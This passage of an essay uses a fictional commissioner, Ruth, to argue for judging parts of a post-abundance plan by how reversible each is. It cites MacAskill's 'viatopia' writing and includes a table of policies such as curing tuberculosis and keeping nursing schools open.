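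Ruth could object that the intermediate state isn't neutral. If machines provide abundance, people may stop needing each other before the reflection has properly begun. A temporary arrangement can also become permanent because it works so well. Foresters first saw Norway spruce as a crop for reviving overused mixed forests, but Scott says it was so profitable that they made little effort to restore those forests. MacAskill, in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), worries similarly that a group might first secure only its hold on power and later fix its laws and values in place. Society could pass the point of no return without anyone planning it.

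*Why viatopia is important*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how people might keep extending a worldwide constitutional convention as they discovered more questions to consider. That would delay irreversible decisions, but somebody would have to decide when to stop extending it. It might be safer for every major arrangement to expire on a fixed date unless people voted to renew it. That would at least make people reconsider each arrangement, even if they were too comfortable to think hard about it.

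The commissioners asked Ruth for one vote on their whole plan. They could instead divide the plan by how easily people could reverse each part.

| Part of the plan | If it proves to be a mistake | A sensible policy now |
|---|---|---|
| Cure tuberculosis | Hard to see how it could | Go ahead |
| Halve working hours | People can lengthen them again | Try it in some towns |
| Close the nursing schools | The skills die out with the last nurses | Keep a few open |
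| Remove the desire to be needed | Nobody would want to go back | Wait |

Ruth could vote for the cure and for shorter hours without first proving what else the future lacks. Keeping a few nursing schools open would cost money, and their students might eventually have very few patients to practice on. But some people would still know how to look after someone, and they could tell a later commission what doing so had been like.
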